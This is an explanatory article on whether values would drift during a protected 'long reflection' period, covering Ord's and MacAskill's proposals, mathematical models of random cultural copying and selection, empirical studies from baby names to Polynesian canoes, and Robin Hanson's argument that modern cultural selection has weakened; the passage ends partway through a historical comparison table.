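# Cultural drift when competitive selection is weakened

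## What is a protected reflection period, and why might competition matter to it?

A protected reflection period is a time when a civilization deliberates about its values while shielded from competition for survival. The best-known proposal is the long reflection, from the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters. It would then spend centuries, or far longer, working out what is valuable before making irreversible choices, such as settling other galaxies. The proposal assumes that values would improve during this time, or at least not decay. Critics doubt this because they think that rivalry between societies kept values in check, and that in a secure civilization values would move with fashion, chance and whatever people happen to find appealing.

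### The long reflection

The standard statement of the idea is in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term future. Ord's strategy for humanity has three phases, which *What is existential security?* lists as reaching existential security, the Long Reflection, and achieving our potential. Existential security means that the risk of extinction, or of another disaster humanity could never recover from, is very low and stays low. In passages quoted in *Reading List Preview* (2022), Ord says that people would then use the Long Reflection to look for a final answer about which kind of future is best. This would be the true answer if moral questions have true answers, and otherwise the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If they never converged, which Ord allows is possible, they would seek the best compromise between the remaining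 views. A note in the book considers a deal in which different worldviews divide the galaxies between them.

MacAskill reaches the same conclusion from moral uncertainty, the idea that nobody should be very confident in their moral views. Aristotle worked hard at ethics and still defended slavery, because he thought some people could not live well without it. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects two interviews in which MacAskill describes a period when extinction risk has fallen to almost nothing, people know and understand far more than anyone does now, and perhaps ten billion of them spend ten thousand years debating what is valuable. He compares this to a person who thinks for a few minutes before choosing a career. He wants as little as possible fixed in advance, including the method of moral inquiry, and he thinks it would be reckless to build obedient AI systems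 and simply tell them to find out what is right and do it. If very well-informed people with all that time failed to converge, he would begin to suspect that there was no fact of the matter.

The stated lengths differ by a factor of about ten thousand. Ord's guess in 2020 was "centuries (or more)". The research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, a centre at Oxford, says "perhaps tens of thousands of years". MacAskill gave ten thousand years in one of his interviews and "a million years or something" in the other. Wei Dai, who writes on AI and philosophy, wrote in 2019 of thousands or millions of years. The economist Robin Hanson quotes that figure, among others, at the start of *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021), his attack on the whole idea. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay of 2026, supposes that AI systems able to automate intellectual work might achieve more in a few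 years than people could in a thousand. These are all guesses, and nobody derives them from a model of how fast moral inquiry goes. The differences matter a good deal for culture, because each generation learns its values from the one before and can learn them slightly wrong, and ten thousand years is about four hundred generations.

Ord would have society delay only radical steps, such as building artificial superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until it could show that the risk was low or unavoidable, or find a safer version. He wants no formal structure for the reflection and no general ban on new technology, and he rejects the picture, suggested by the name, of a planet of philosophers who have stopped doing anything else. His fullest recent account is a comment on Dai's (2026) post *The Long (Self-)Correction*, which argues that humans need more than time to think. Among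 other flaws, Dai says, they are bad at philosophy, misjudge how bad they are, and treat morality as a contest for status. Ord accepts most of this and regards Dai's proposal as part of his own. He thinks philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have greatly improved morality over some three thousand years, and he would let this old and messy process continue. In his view, it should reach a good outcome if humanity removes the traps in which it could get stuck and waits long enough.

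That argument extrapolates from a record of three thousand years, and throughout that time societies were also fighting, outgrowing and imitating one another. The record therefore can't directly show whether the improvement would continue without that rivalry.

### Why wait, and what waiting costs

Space settlement is the usual example of a choice to postpone because it is so hard to reverse. Settlers would take their values with them, and nobody could easily call them back from another galaxy. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that if earlier societies had been able to settle space, they would have spread slavery a few hundred years ago and segregation sixty years ago, and that today we might spread factory farming.

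The same essay has a less obvious example from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. On the view called totalism, the value of a population is its total welfare. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only by the amount its welfare exceeds some threshold, and a life below the threshold subtracts value. If the reachable universe were filled with barely happy minds, a totalist might regard this as a triumph, since so many small amounts of welfare would add up to a very large total. A critical-level theorist would count every one of those lives as a loss if the threshold is above that level of welfare, and would prefer an empty universe. Both are serious views with able defenders, and a civilization that settled space according to the wrong one could waste nearly all the value it might have created, or produce a universe worse than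 an empty one.

The reference entry *long reflection* reports the criticism that reaching security may itself require large irreversible decisions about space, world government or the enhancement of human minds, the same decisions that people were supposed to postpone. If the criticism is right, a civilization would enter its reflection with some values already built into the arrangements that protect it.

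Waiting also has a price, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, works it out. He defines the affectable universe as the region that anything leaving here now, at up to the speed of light, could ever reach. It contains about 20 billion galaxies, and its volume shrinks each year by about one part in 5 billion. In absolute terms this is enormous, around three galaxies for every year of delay. Ord argues that for most purposes the proportion is what counts, and the proportion is tiny:

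| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |

Ord based the upper bound in his 2026 comment on this calculation. He says there that the reflection would ideally take thousands of years, and that humanity could take millions before it began to lose appreciable fractions of the future. The figures depend on the standard cosmological model, in which the expansion of space keeps accelerating, and Ord warns that the limits might not hold if that model is badly wrong.

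Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives a rougher estimate of the value lost to delay, something like a billionth of the total per year. That is five times Ord's rate, but the difference matters little in practice. A reflection of ten thousand years would lose one part in 500,000 of the total value at Ord's rate and one part in 100,000 at Christiano's. Even MacAskill's million years would lose only 0.02% or 0.1%, respectively.

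Ord's figure leaves out the chance that humanity dies out while it is reflecting, an objection that a reader of *For A Deep Reflection* raises in the comments. The proposal's answer is to reach security first. The figure also leaves out any change in what people want. Ord points out that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved what civilization accomplished in each galaxy by more than one part in 5 billion. But if ten thousand years of waiting changed a civilization's values so that it accomplished one part in a thousand less of real worth in each galaxy, the damage would be hundreds of times larger than the loss of galaxies. Since the loss of galaxies is so small, whether the wait is worthwhile depends almost entirely on whether values get better or worse in the meantime.

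Ord mentions this risk, but for a civilization that has already spread out. Over billions of years, its values might change so much that its original aims fail and something very different replaces them. He thinks it is unclear whether that would generally be good or bad.

### Culture, selection and drift

In the study of cultural change, culture means the behaviour, norms and values that people acquire from one another by teaching and imitation, such as taking off one's shoes at a friend's door. It excludes behaviour that nobody has to learn, such as shivering in the cold.

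Selection occurs when some cultural variants, or whole societies, persist and spread more than others because of what they do for those who have them. Suppose two fishing villages tie their nets with different knots, and one knot slips. The boats that use it bring home fewer fish, the families who own them copy their neighbours or move away, and after a generation the bad knot is gone, even if nobody understood why. When norms spread because the societies that hold them conquer others, outgrow them or attract imitators, the process is selection between societies, which anthropologists also call cultural group selection. Critics of the long reflection mainly have this process in mind, and they regard it as an anchor, meaning a process that pulls values back toward some target when they stray from it.

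In the strict sense, drift is a change in how common a variant is that comes only from chance in who copies whom. Suppose two cooks fold dumplings differently, but both folds take the same time and the dumplings taste the same. If one cook happens to take on five apprentices and the other takes on one, the first cook's fold becomes the common one by luck. Hanson uses the word more broadly, for any cultural change that adaptive pressure does not constrain, including predictable change. If the puddings in a prosperous town get sweeter every decade because people like sugar, and nobody's survival depends on pudding, that is drift in Hanson's sense. It is not drift in the strict sense, because a liking for sugar pushes every cook the same way.

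A value or practice is adaptive if it helps a lineage or society survive and grow. Storing grain against a bad harvest is adaptive. Raiding the neighbours for slaves has sometimes been adaptive too, so a value can be adaptive without being right. Correct values are those that are true, if there are moral truths, and otherwise those that people would endorse after good reflection. A father might read his daughter's diary, later listen calmly to her side, and conclude that he was wrong to read it. If his conclusion would survive further thought and further facts, he has moved toward a correct value. The long reflection is a search for correct values, whereas selection, where it works, produces adaptive ones.

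### Four forces that move values

Four kinds of force can change what a society values: selection, chance, human psychology, and reasons. Any of them could lead a country's schools to give up caning. Selection would be the cause if schools that caned turned out worse pupils and lost pupils to schools that did not. It would be chance if a handful of widely imitated head teachers happened to dislike the cane for reasons unrelated to its merits. It would be psychology if people found the sight of a crying child hard to bear, and stories about crying children spread further than statistics about discipline. And it would be reasons if somebody showed that caning did not improve behaviour, or that the usual justification for it would equally justify beating adults, and people changed their minds because the argument was good.

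A norm can change through selection, chance, psychological pull or reasoning. An observer who saw only the result could not tell which was responsible, but the cause affects what happens next. A norm that rests on selection lasts as long as it helps the group compete. One that spread by chance can also disappear by chance. Psychological pull tends to keep pushing in the same direction whether or not anything supports the next step, so a society that gave up caning out of tenderness might give up examinations for the same reason. A change that rests on reasons should go only as far as the reasons support, and reverse if someone finds a mistake in them.

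Selection is easy to confuse with psychology, since an idea can also spread because it is catchy. A rumour or slogan may spread very efficiently while doing nothing for the people who repeat it, or while harming them. Its success looks like selection, but it comes from the idea's fit with human attention and memory rather than from any benefit to its holders, so it belongs with psychology. So does much of the competition that would survive in a secure world. People would still compete for status, office and admirers, and Dai counts status among the strongest human motives. But a society with bad enough norms would no longer be at risk of failing and being replaced by a better-run one.

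A protected reflection period removes that prospect, and most of the force of selection with it. Chance, psychology and reasons remain. Defenders of the long reflection expect reasons to dominate once people have safety and time. If chance dominated, values would change at random, and a civilization would end its reflection with arbitrary ones. If psychology dominated, values would move steadily toward whatever human minds find comfortable or exciting. To the people involved, this could look very much like the convergence that MacAskill hopes for, because they would all be coming to hold the same values. So it matters which of the three would be strongest once selection has weakened, and whether it would bring values closer to the correct ones or move them further away.

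## How does culture change when nothing selects among the variants?

Chance is the easiest force to study among those that would remain in a protected reflection period, because it has an exact theory. Population geneticists developed the theory for genes, and researchers on culture borrowed it to work out how culture would change if nobody favoured one variant over another. It lets us calculate how fast drift in the strict sense changes a population, and how large an advantage a variant needs before selection outweighs chance.

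### Copying at random

Suppose that in a village of N people, some greet strangers with a bow and the rest shake hands. In each generation, N newcomers replace the old villagers, and each newcomer copies the greeting of a random old villager. Nobody prefers either greeting. By luck, some villagers have several imitators and others have none, so the share of people who bow rises in some generations and falls in others. If it reaches zero, nobody is left to copy bowing from, and it disappears. The same can happen to the handshake, so unless someone invents a new greeting, the village will eventually have only one.

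The chance that bowing takes over equals its starting share. This is because, after enough generations, everybody's greeting can be traced back through the copying to the same villager in the first generation. Nothing distinguishes the villagers, so each is equally likely to be that person. If 30 out of 100 bowed at the start, bowing has a 30% chance of taking over. A greeting that one villager has just invented has a 1% chance.

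Small populations lose their variety faster. In a village of N people, two newcomers copy the same person with probability 1/N, in which case they greet alike. The probability that two villagers greet differently therefore falls, on average, by a fraction 1/N in each generation. It halves in about 7 generations in a village of 10 and in about 700 in a village of 1,000. Lansing and Cox (2011), in *The Domain of the Replicators*, illustrate this with a bag of marbles, all of different colours. Someone repeatedly takes out two, throws one away, duplicates the other and puts the matching pair back. Eventually all the marbles have the same colour, after an average of 81 draws for a bag of ten and nearly a million for a bag of 1,000.

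On these assumptions, drift in the strict sense would hardly affect a large civilization. If half of MacAskill's ten billion people held a norm at the start, chance would typically change that share by about 0.01 percentage points over his ten thousand years, or about 400 generations. In a population of 1,000, the typical change over the same period would be almost 29 points.

But people do not copy one another evenly. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* points out that a few people with outsized influence shrink a population's effective size, which is the size of an evenly copying population that would drift as much. If ten billion people all took their values from the same thousand celebrities and teachers, and each new thousand copied the last at random, values would drift about as much as in a town of 1,000.

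### When selection is stronger than luck

Now suppose that one variant has an advantage s, so that its holders attract a fraction s more imitators than other people do. A standard approximation from population genetics gives the chance that a single new copy of it will take over the whole population:

P = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The formula applies to the haploid case, in which each individual carries one copy of a gene or, in culture, one variant of a norm.

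If s is 0.01, an advantage of 1%, then in a population of 1,000 the top of the fraction is 0.0198 and the bottom is almost exactly 1, so the new variant succeeds about 2% of the time. Without any advantage it would succeed 0.1% of the time, so selection multiplies its chances by about twenty, although bad luck still eliminates it in 98 cases out of 100. In a population of ten, the bottom of the fraction is 0.181, and the same advantage raises the chance of success only from 10% to about 10.9%.

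What matters is the product of N and s. If it is well above 1, a helpful variant's chance is about 2s, whatever the size of the population. If it is well below 1, the chance is about 1/N, just as under random copying. The formula also works for harmful variants, with a negative s:

| Population size N | Variant with a 1% advantage | Variant with no effect | Variant with a 1% disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|
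| 10 | 10.9% | 10% | 9.1% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 0.1% | about 4 in 100 billion |

When selection acts between societies, N is the number of societies rather than people. Among a thousand small independent peoples, a norm that made a society 1% more successful would have a real advantage, and an equally harmful one would practically never take over. In a world of ten large blocs, both would do about as well as a norm with no effect. If the world becomes one civilization, N is 1 and the formula gives any norm a probability of 1 of taking over, whether s is positive or negative, because a norm that the civilization adopts has taken over every society there is. Having few societies therefore weakens selection between them even if they compete as hard as ever.

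Selection among ten societies can still have some effect. A norm with a 20% advantage would take over about a third of the time, rather than a tenth, so a handful of rivals could eliminate ruinous norms while missing slightly bad ones. The model is crude, because real societies differ in size and location and do not take turns copying one another at random. If most of them imitate one leading power, the effective number of societies is lower than the actual number.

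There is some dispute about how often small groups have lost something useful by chance. Madsen (2012), in *Neutral Cultural Transmission in Time Averaged Archaeological Assemblages*, notes that a small enough population can lose even valuable technologies and knowledge because too few people happened to learn them. A related prediction is that larger populations should keep a more varied and complex culture. Billiard and Alvergne (2017), in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, a review of research on chance in culture, cite experiments and field observations that tested this prediction, but also critics who reject it because its supporters measured complexity too vaguely and assumed unrealistic kinds of learning.

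### Values with and without an anchor

Bowing and shaking hands are separate options, but many values are matters of degree, such as how much weight people give to strangers compared with their own relatives. A common way to model a quantity of this kind is to let it wander at random while something pulls it back toward a target:

dx = −k(x − θ)dt + σdW

Here x is the value, θ is the target, and k is the strength of the pull. In a short time dt, the pull closes a fraction k·dt of the gap between x and θ. The last term adds random knocks of size σ, which are as likely to push the value up as down. The pull could come from any anchor. If it comes from selection between societies, θ is the most adaptive value, which need not be the correct one.

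Let k be 0.5 per century and σ be 1. Each century, the knocks add σ² to the variance of x (the square of its typical distance from the average), and the pull removes 2k times the current variance. The two balance when the variance is σ²/(2k), which here is 1, so the value usually stays within a unit or two of its target, however long the process runs. If k is zero, nothing offsets the knocks, and the typical distance from the starting point is σ times the square root of the number of centuries elapsed. That distance reaches 10 after 100 centuries and keeps growing.

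The target may move too, since a norm that helped farmers may not help factory workers. If θ moves at a steady speed v, the value lags behind, and the gap grows until the pull, which is k times the gap, moves the value as fast as the target. The gap then settles at v/k. The table gives the value's position after 100 centuries when it starts on the target and σ is 1. In the last column, the target moves 0.1 units per century.

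| Pull k, per century | Typical distance due to random knocks | Average gap behind a moving target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.05 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 0.005 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Moderately weakening the anchor does more harm when the target moves. When k falls from 0.5 to 0.05, the random spread roughly triples, but the gap behind the target becomes ten times as large. At a hundredth of its original strength, the anchor makes almost no difference, at least over ten thousand years.

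A constant psychological push has the same effect as a moving target. If people's liking for comfort moves a value by 0.1 units per century, an anchor with k at 0.5 keeps it within 0.2 units of the target. Without an anchor, the push moves it 10 units in 100 centuries, about as far as the random knocks typically would. Over a million years, the longest of MacAskill's figures, the push would move it 1,000 units and the knocks only about 100, because steady movement grows in proportion to time and random movement in proportion to the square root of time. For a very long reflection, a weak bias in one direction would be more dangerous than a lot of noise. Movement caused by such a bias is drift in Hanson's sense, though not in the strict sense.

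Copying can be biased in one direction even when nobody wants the result. Billiard and Alvergne describe a model in which craftsmen copying an object do not notice size differences of less than about 3%. Their errors are proportional to the object's size, so they copy small objects more accurately than large ones, and the object tends to shrink over many rounds of copying.

Nobody has measured k, σ or v for a moral value, so this is only an illustration, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The model also assumes one target and a pull proportional to the distance from it. A real society might have several stable sets of norms, or an anchor that acts only when things have gone badly wrong.

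### Names, pots and patents

Researchers have looked for random copying in real records, mostly of things that seem to matter little. The best-known attempt, *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004), simulated populations of 125 to 1,000 people in which each newcomer usually copied someone at random but had a small chance, μ, of inventing something new. After 1,000 generations, the researchers counted how many times each variant had appeared. A few variants were very common and most were rare. The pattern was close to a power law, with the proportion of variants that had v copies being about C/v^α, where C is a constant. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line and α is its steepness. The value of α depended on the population size, N, times μ, which is the average number of new variants per generation.

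They then compared this pattern with three kinds of record. A sample of 6.3 million people from the 1990 United States census contained 4,275 female first names and 1,219 male ones. Both sets fitted a power law, with α at 1.93 for women and 1.73 for men. From the numbers of names alone, the model predicted that the line would be 0.13 steeper for girls, and the difference was 0.14 in lists of popular baby names for each decade of the century. Hahn and Bentley had analysed those lists earlier, in *Drift as a mechanism for cultural change*, and found that the power law lasted for a hundred years while the population grew and names came and went.

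The pots came from early farming settlements along 1.3 kilometres of the Merzbach, a river in western Germany, where people lived for more than 400 years from about 5300 BC. The 35 decorative motifs on them also followed a power law. According to the model, the line should have been less steep in the smaller settlements, but it was almost equally steep in all four. Bentley and colleagues infer that potters copied freely from neighbouring settlements and so formed one population. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing a result that the simpler version of their model had not predicted.

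Bentley and colleagues also used 2.92 million American patents filed since 1963, treating each citation of an earlier patent as an act of copying. The model fit these data less well. The line for all patents was flat below about ten citations and far steeper above that than any line in the simulations. To reproduce even the gentler line for compact-disc patents alone, the model would have needed about 1.4 million newly cited patents in each round. They suspect the fit was poor because the patent office requires inventors to cite relevant work. The model did better at comparing groups of patents. From the line for compact-disc patents, they predicted an α of 3.11 for automobile patents, where the observed value was 3.23, and 3.70 for all patents, where it was 3.75.

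They concluded that people's cultural and economic choices are often neutral about the value of what they choose.

### Why a good fit does not show that copying was random

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence allows. Parents have reasons for the names they choose. One couple honours a grandmother, another wants something short, and a third rejects a name because of a boy they disliked at school. If the reasons vary enough between couples, they cancel out, and the totals look as if everyone had copied at random. Lansing and Cox accept the result on names, but note that the data only fail to reject random copying and do not prove it. Madsen adds that a population can look neutral as a whole even if some people follow the majority and others seek novelty.

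Different mathematical assumptions can also lead to the same result. Blythe (2011), in *Neutral Evolution*, varied how speakers in a model of language remember words, how many they replace at a time and whom they talk to, and found that a wide range of these rules leads to the same equation. In a published reply to Lansing and Cox, Bentley and Hahn concede that many models with selection can produce the same patterns as models without it. They also expect that studies of smaller communities within the United States would find some names strongly favoured.

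Another of their caveats, which matters more for values, is that the variants in use can be neutral even if other possible variants would not be. Parents may choose at random between two ordinary names but never consider using an insult as a name. Similarly, the differences among a society's norms might be harmless because selection has already removed the harmful norms. Someone who measured the remaining norms would find no selection among them and might conclude that selection could stop without any loss. But if it did stop, nothing would prevent the harmful norms from returning.

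Later studies with better data have mostly counted against pure random copying. O'Dwyer and Kandler (2017), in *Inferring processes of cultural transmission*, derived the exact distribution that the model predicts when generations overlap. Part of it is a power law with a fixed exponent of −3/2, whereas Bentley and colleagues had thought the exponent depended on population size and the rate of invention. In a complete record of Australian baby names, the prediction fitted the popular names but not the full set, which included rare ones. A model in which parents were biased against new names reproduced the whole distribution. Such a bias would have been hard to see in the American lists by decade, which contained only the thousand most popular names for each sex.

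Billiard and Alvergne report two more problems with random copying. First names and dog breeds that become popular quickly also lose popularity quickly, which random copying does not predict. A later analysis that followed the motifs on the Merzbach pots through time rejected random copying. An earlier study of the same pots had suggested a preference for rare motifs in the later phases.

Rejecting random copying does not establish selection either. *Random Copying in Space* (Blythe 2011) shows that copying can depart from the simple model merely because people copy those near them. Archaeologists face another problem, because a layer of broken pots may have built up over generations. When Madsen simulated random copying and pooled the results over long periods, the usual tests rejected random copying far too often, although it was the only process in the simulation.

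### Records of who copied whom

A laboratory can avoid part of this problem because experimenters see each act of copying. *Human Communication Systems Evolve by Cultural Selection* (Fay, Tamariz and colleagues, 2014) analysed an experiment in which people communicated 16 concepts, such as "art gallery" or "soap opera", by drawing on a shared screen without using words. Participants in four groups of eight worked in pairs, changing partners until they had met everyone else in their group. For "soap opera", members of one group began by drawing a television, a shower, a love heart, or a bar of soap with a musical note. Those who began with another sign kept it until they encountered the soap and note, then switched. By the fourth round everyone was using some version of the soap and note.

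The 16 concepts and four groups gave 64 such histories. Fay and colleagues fitted models to each history in which people could be biased toward their own or their partner's signs, and toward a particular sign because of its content. They counted a bias as established when the data were at least 19 times as likely under the best model with that bias as under the best model without it.

Significant evidence of bias appeared in 72% of the histories. In 23% the bias concerned only the content of the signs, in 16% it concerned only whose sign to use, and in 14% it concerned both. In the other 19% some bias was present, but its type was unclear. The remaining 28% were consistent with drift only in the weak sense that no bias reached the threshold. People usually stuck to their own sign unless they met a better one.

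This is good evidence that people do not copy at random when one variant works better and they can see that it does. Earlier work on the same drawings had found that the winning signs were easier to learn and to use. When a sign spreads because it is easier to use, that is selection, since ease of use benefits the people who draw it. But a sign can also spread for the psychological reason that it is easier to remember, and in this experiment the winning signs had both advantages. Players also learned within seconds whether a drawing had worked, whereas a society that adopts a new norm for raising children may wait a generation to find out, and may never be sure.

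### Outriggers and figureheads

Rogers and Ehrlich (2008), in *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, compared how fast functional and symbolic features of Polynesian canoes changed in the same populations. *Human culture subject to natural selection, Stanford study shows* (2008), an announcement of the research, describes functional features such as how builders attach an outrigger or sew hull planks together with coconut fibre, which may decide whether a crew returns from fishing, war or a voyage of settlement. Its examples of symbolic features include painted paddles, shell inlays and carved figureheads, which presumably make no difference to survival. Rogers and Ehrlich found that the functional features had changed more slowly, as one would expect if crews who tried worse designs were more likely to die at sea.

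The finding is consistent with selection holding functional designs in place, but it has other possible explanations. Builders may copy more cautiously when their lives depend on the result, and *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples* makes the general point that selection on canoe structure is hard to separate from biases in how people learn. Rates of invention may also differ. Under random copying, a population of N people produces Nμ new variants per generation, where μ is the rate of invention. Each has a 1/N chance of eventually taking over, so new variants replace old ones at the long-run rate μ, whatever the population size. If carvers often invented new figureheads and nobody experimented with outriggers, figureheads would change faster even if shipwrecks never eliminated bad designs.

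The decoration is not a clear case of chance either. In a later study, *Inferring population histories using cultural data*, Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich (2009) described symbolic features as probably under cultural selection for rapid divergence, which would happen if each island group wanted its canoes to look different from its neighbours'. Selection may therefore have sped up change in these features, so the comparison does not measure how quickly a feature drifts once selection stops.

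Studies of other customs suggest that this difference in speed is not limited to boats. Currie and Mace (2014), in *Evolution of cultural traits occurs at similar relative rates*, compared social and cultural traits in sub-Saharan Africa with those in island southeast Asia and the Pacific, and found that traits that changed relatively fast in one region tended to do so in the other. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* cites their work for the claim that traits tied to the environment, such as technology, change more slowly than those tied to social life, possibly because mistakes about the environment do more harm. Moral norms are hard to place on this scale. A norm about sharing food in a famine can affect survival, as an outrigger does, while a norm about table manners is closer to a decorative figurehead, but for many norms nobody knows which comparison is right.

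### How much popularity owes to luck

In random copying, people ignore quality. Salganik, Dodds and Watts tested a less extreme situation, in which people could judge quality for themselves. In *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* (2006), 14,341 participants in an online music market could download songs they did not know, and only some could see what earlier participants had chosen. Stronger social influence made the songs' success more unequal and harder to predict. The best songs still rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other outcome was possible.

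*Leading the Herd astray* describes a follow-up with 12,207 participants in which the researchers inverted the popularity rankings, so that unpopular songs appeared popular and vice versa. For most songs, the false ranking gradually became true. Although participants had heard the music and could have judged it for themselves, their beliefs about other people's taste were enough to change which songs succeeded.

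These experiments come closer than the baby names to the way a value might spread in a secure society, since people have their own opinions and also look at what others think. In the pull-and-noise model, the participants' own judgment acted as a weak anchor, strong enough to stop a terrible song from winning but too weak to decide among the many songs in the middle. Values might behave the same way, with people reliably rejecting monstrous ones while luck and imitation settled the rest. However, downloading a song commits nobody to anything, and listeners have little reason to argue with strangers about it. People do argue about political and moral opinions, and an argument can change the result in a way that a download count cannot. Researchers have run similar experiments on these opinions.

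## Why does Robin Hanson think modern values are drifting?

Hanson thinks that selection between societies has already weakened by accident, and that the deepest norms of the modern world have been going astray for a century or more. If he is right, the present is an early trial of a protected reflection period. Rich and peaceful societies have had several generations to change their norms, with little risk of conquest or famine if they chose badly.

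Hanson came to the idea through birth rates. He told Ivan in a podcast interview, *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, that he had realised a shrinking population would innovate less. He looked for the causes of falling births and found about half a dozen cultural trends that all pushed births down. He then read the standard works on cultural evolution and concluded that the process itself had broken. His list of posts on the subject, *My Culture Posts*, has two entries from 2018, beginning with "On Value Drift", three from the last months of 2023, and 44 from 2024. In April 2024 he published "Beware Cultural Drift" in the magazine Quillette, and he explained the essay at length on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 235*). A month after the essay, in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, Hanson (2024) wondered whether "maladaptive culture" would be a better name for the problem.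 His February 2025 post *Our Big Oops* is the most compact version of the argument.

### Staying on the road

*Our Big Oops* compares cultural evolution to driving. A car stays on the road if it is not going too fast, the road is not too winding or bumpy, and the driver responds to bends with little delay or error. If enough of these conditions get worse, the car will eventually leave the road, even if none would be enough alone. Hanson argues that culture similarly needs enough variety and selection to stay adaptive, relative to how fast the environment changes and how much cultures change for internal reasons.

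Hanson asked Ivan to imagine a space in which every point is a possible culture, with a region where cultures do well. Cultures inside the region grow and split, and cultures outside it shrink and die. The region moves as technology and circumstances change, and the cultures also drift. No particular culture has to follow the region, as long as some happen to be where it is going, because their descendants will replace the others. On this view, selection primarily stops things from getting worse and secondarily improves them.

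In a simple model with very many societies, a fraction u of those with a sound norm slip into a harmful one each generation. The harmful norm lowers a society's chance of survival by a fraction s, and the survivors fill the empty places in proportion to their numbers. The harmful norm's share of societies then settles at u/s, where selection removes it as fast as new slips add to it. If u is larger than s, selection can't remove it fast enough, and the harmful norm takes over everywhere.

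| Societies that slip per generation (u) | Loss of survival from the harmful norm (s) | Long-run share with the harmful norm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 2% | 50% |
| 5% | 2% | 100% |

Multiplying u by five, or dividing s by five, raises the harmful share from a tenth to a half. If both happen, the sound norm disappears. Hanson fears this kind of failure because he thinks all the relevant conditions got worse at about the same time.

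The model assumes that harmful changes are removed only when societies die, and its result depends heavily on this assumption. If there were no selection at all, but 5% of sound societies slipped in each generation and 20% of the harmful ones noticed their mistake and went back, the harmful share would settle at a fifth. Weak selection is therefore most dangerous to societies that are also bad at recognising their errors, so Hanson must also claim that societies are bad at this, and he does. In *I Fear Maladaptive Culture* he says that reason is not the main driver of the rapid changes in cultural norms. On The Jim Rutt Show he compares cultural change to copying DNA or running a computer chip, where small errors do no harm because something checks for them. Firms test new products before they sell them. He can't find a comparable check on changes in values, apart from the conservative instinct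 to distrust them.

### What individuals cannot try for themselves

Hanson thinks some parts of culture are still doing well. Anyone can try a new recipe or a new way of running a warehouse, and others can copy it if it works. Practices like these vary enormously, and the failures disappear quickly. He grants that innovation in technology and business is faster than ever.

Hanson worries about norms that people can't easily change on their own, and in *Our Big Oops* he reserves the word "culture" for these. Some are hard to change because others punish anyone who deviates. Others are equilibria in the game theory sense, which means each person does best to follow them as long as everyone else does. For example, a single motorist can't find out whether a country would be better off driving on the left. Only whole societies can vary such norms, so any trial and error has to happen at the level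 of whole societies.

Hanson compares these norms to the features that define a biological species. Members of a species must share a basic structure to mate, so this structure can improve only if some species flourish and others die out. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, a critical summary of a talk he gave in 2024, lists as his first premise that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them, and that the same holds for cultures.

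Hanson offers evidence from biology and industry. Fragmented habitats such as reefs, rivers and rainforests contain many small species, and he says that more of today's life descends from these places than from large open habitats. When Ivan asked how big the difference was, Hanson called it substantial but said he would have to go back to the papers. Hanson also says that industries with many small firms innovate more overall than industries with a few large ones, even though a new idea spreads more easily inside a large firm. Neither example involves moral norms, and industries with many small firms may innovate more because they are often young and have more left to discover.

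Ivan also doubted the comparison between cultures and species, because ideas spread between cultures more readily than genes spread between species. A company's finance department may have more in common with finance departments elsewhere than with the company's own engineers. Hanson responded by dropping the idea of a single boundary and asking, for each kind of behaviour, at what scale people are allowed to differ: the family, the company, the city, the nation or the world. He is most concerned about legal and moral matters on which people feel strongly that nobody should be allowed to differ. His example is the sale of human organs, which only Iran permits (he says "donation" but must mean sale). Even if it worked very well there, it could spread only if whole countries were persuaded to allow it.

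This reply improves the argument but narrows it to the claim that a particular set of norms, rather than culture as a whole, is free to drift. Finding out which norms belong in that set would mean checking them one by one, and many fall somewhere between those set by society and those individuals can choose for themselves. A couple can't change the law on divorce, for example, but they can decide how strictly to raise their children, even if the neighbours disapprove.

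### The evidence from companies

Hanson uses corporate culture as a smaller case that is easier to study. A company's culture is about the size of the small societies in which humans evolved, so people should be fairly good at managing it. Its leaders can dismiss almost anyone and can make a lot of money if they succeed. Yet he thinks company cultures change quickly, usually for the worse, and that attempts to rescue them mostly fail. Rutt, a former executive who led two such rescues, guessed that perhaps a third succeed. Hanson says industries still improve, mainly because better companies replace worse ones. He expects nations and civilizations to do worse than companies at managing their cultures, because they are much larger and their leaders have less power over culture and less to gain from fixing it.

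Rutt instead blamed the decay on managers and employees who pursue their own interests at the company's expense. Their harmful habits spread because they benefit the individuals who have them, so this is also selection, but it acts on people inside the firm and harms the firm. The two men also noticed that any company still operating after ten years has passed a severe filter. Its culture was probably unusually good, or it was lucky, and either way later changes would tend to bring it back toward the average. This fits Hanson's account of random change, since a random change to an unusually good culture usually makes it worse. It also means that the decline of old firms is not evidence of a special force that corrupts them.

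### From hundreds of thousands of cultures to one

The historical part of the argument compares the world of about 1700 with the present. Hanson made the comparison in *Our Big Oops* and went through it again, condition by condition, with Ivan:

| Condition | Around 1700 | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Variety | Hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures | One or two hundred national cultures, then one dominant elite culture |
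| Selection | War, famine and plague | Mainly differences in birth rates, which take centuries to act |
| Change in the environment | A doubling about every 1,000 years | A doubling in less than 20 years |
| Change from within | Slow and mostly unnoticed | Fast and often deliberate |

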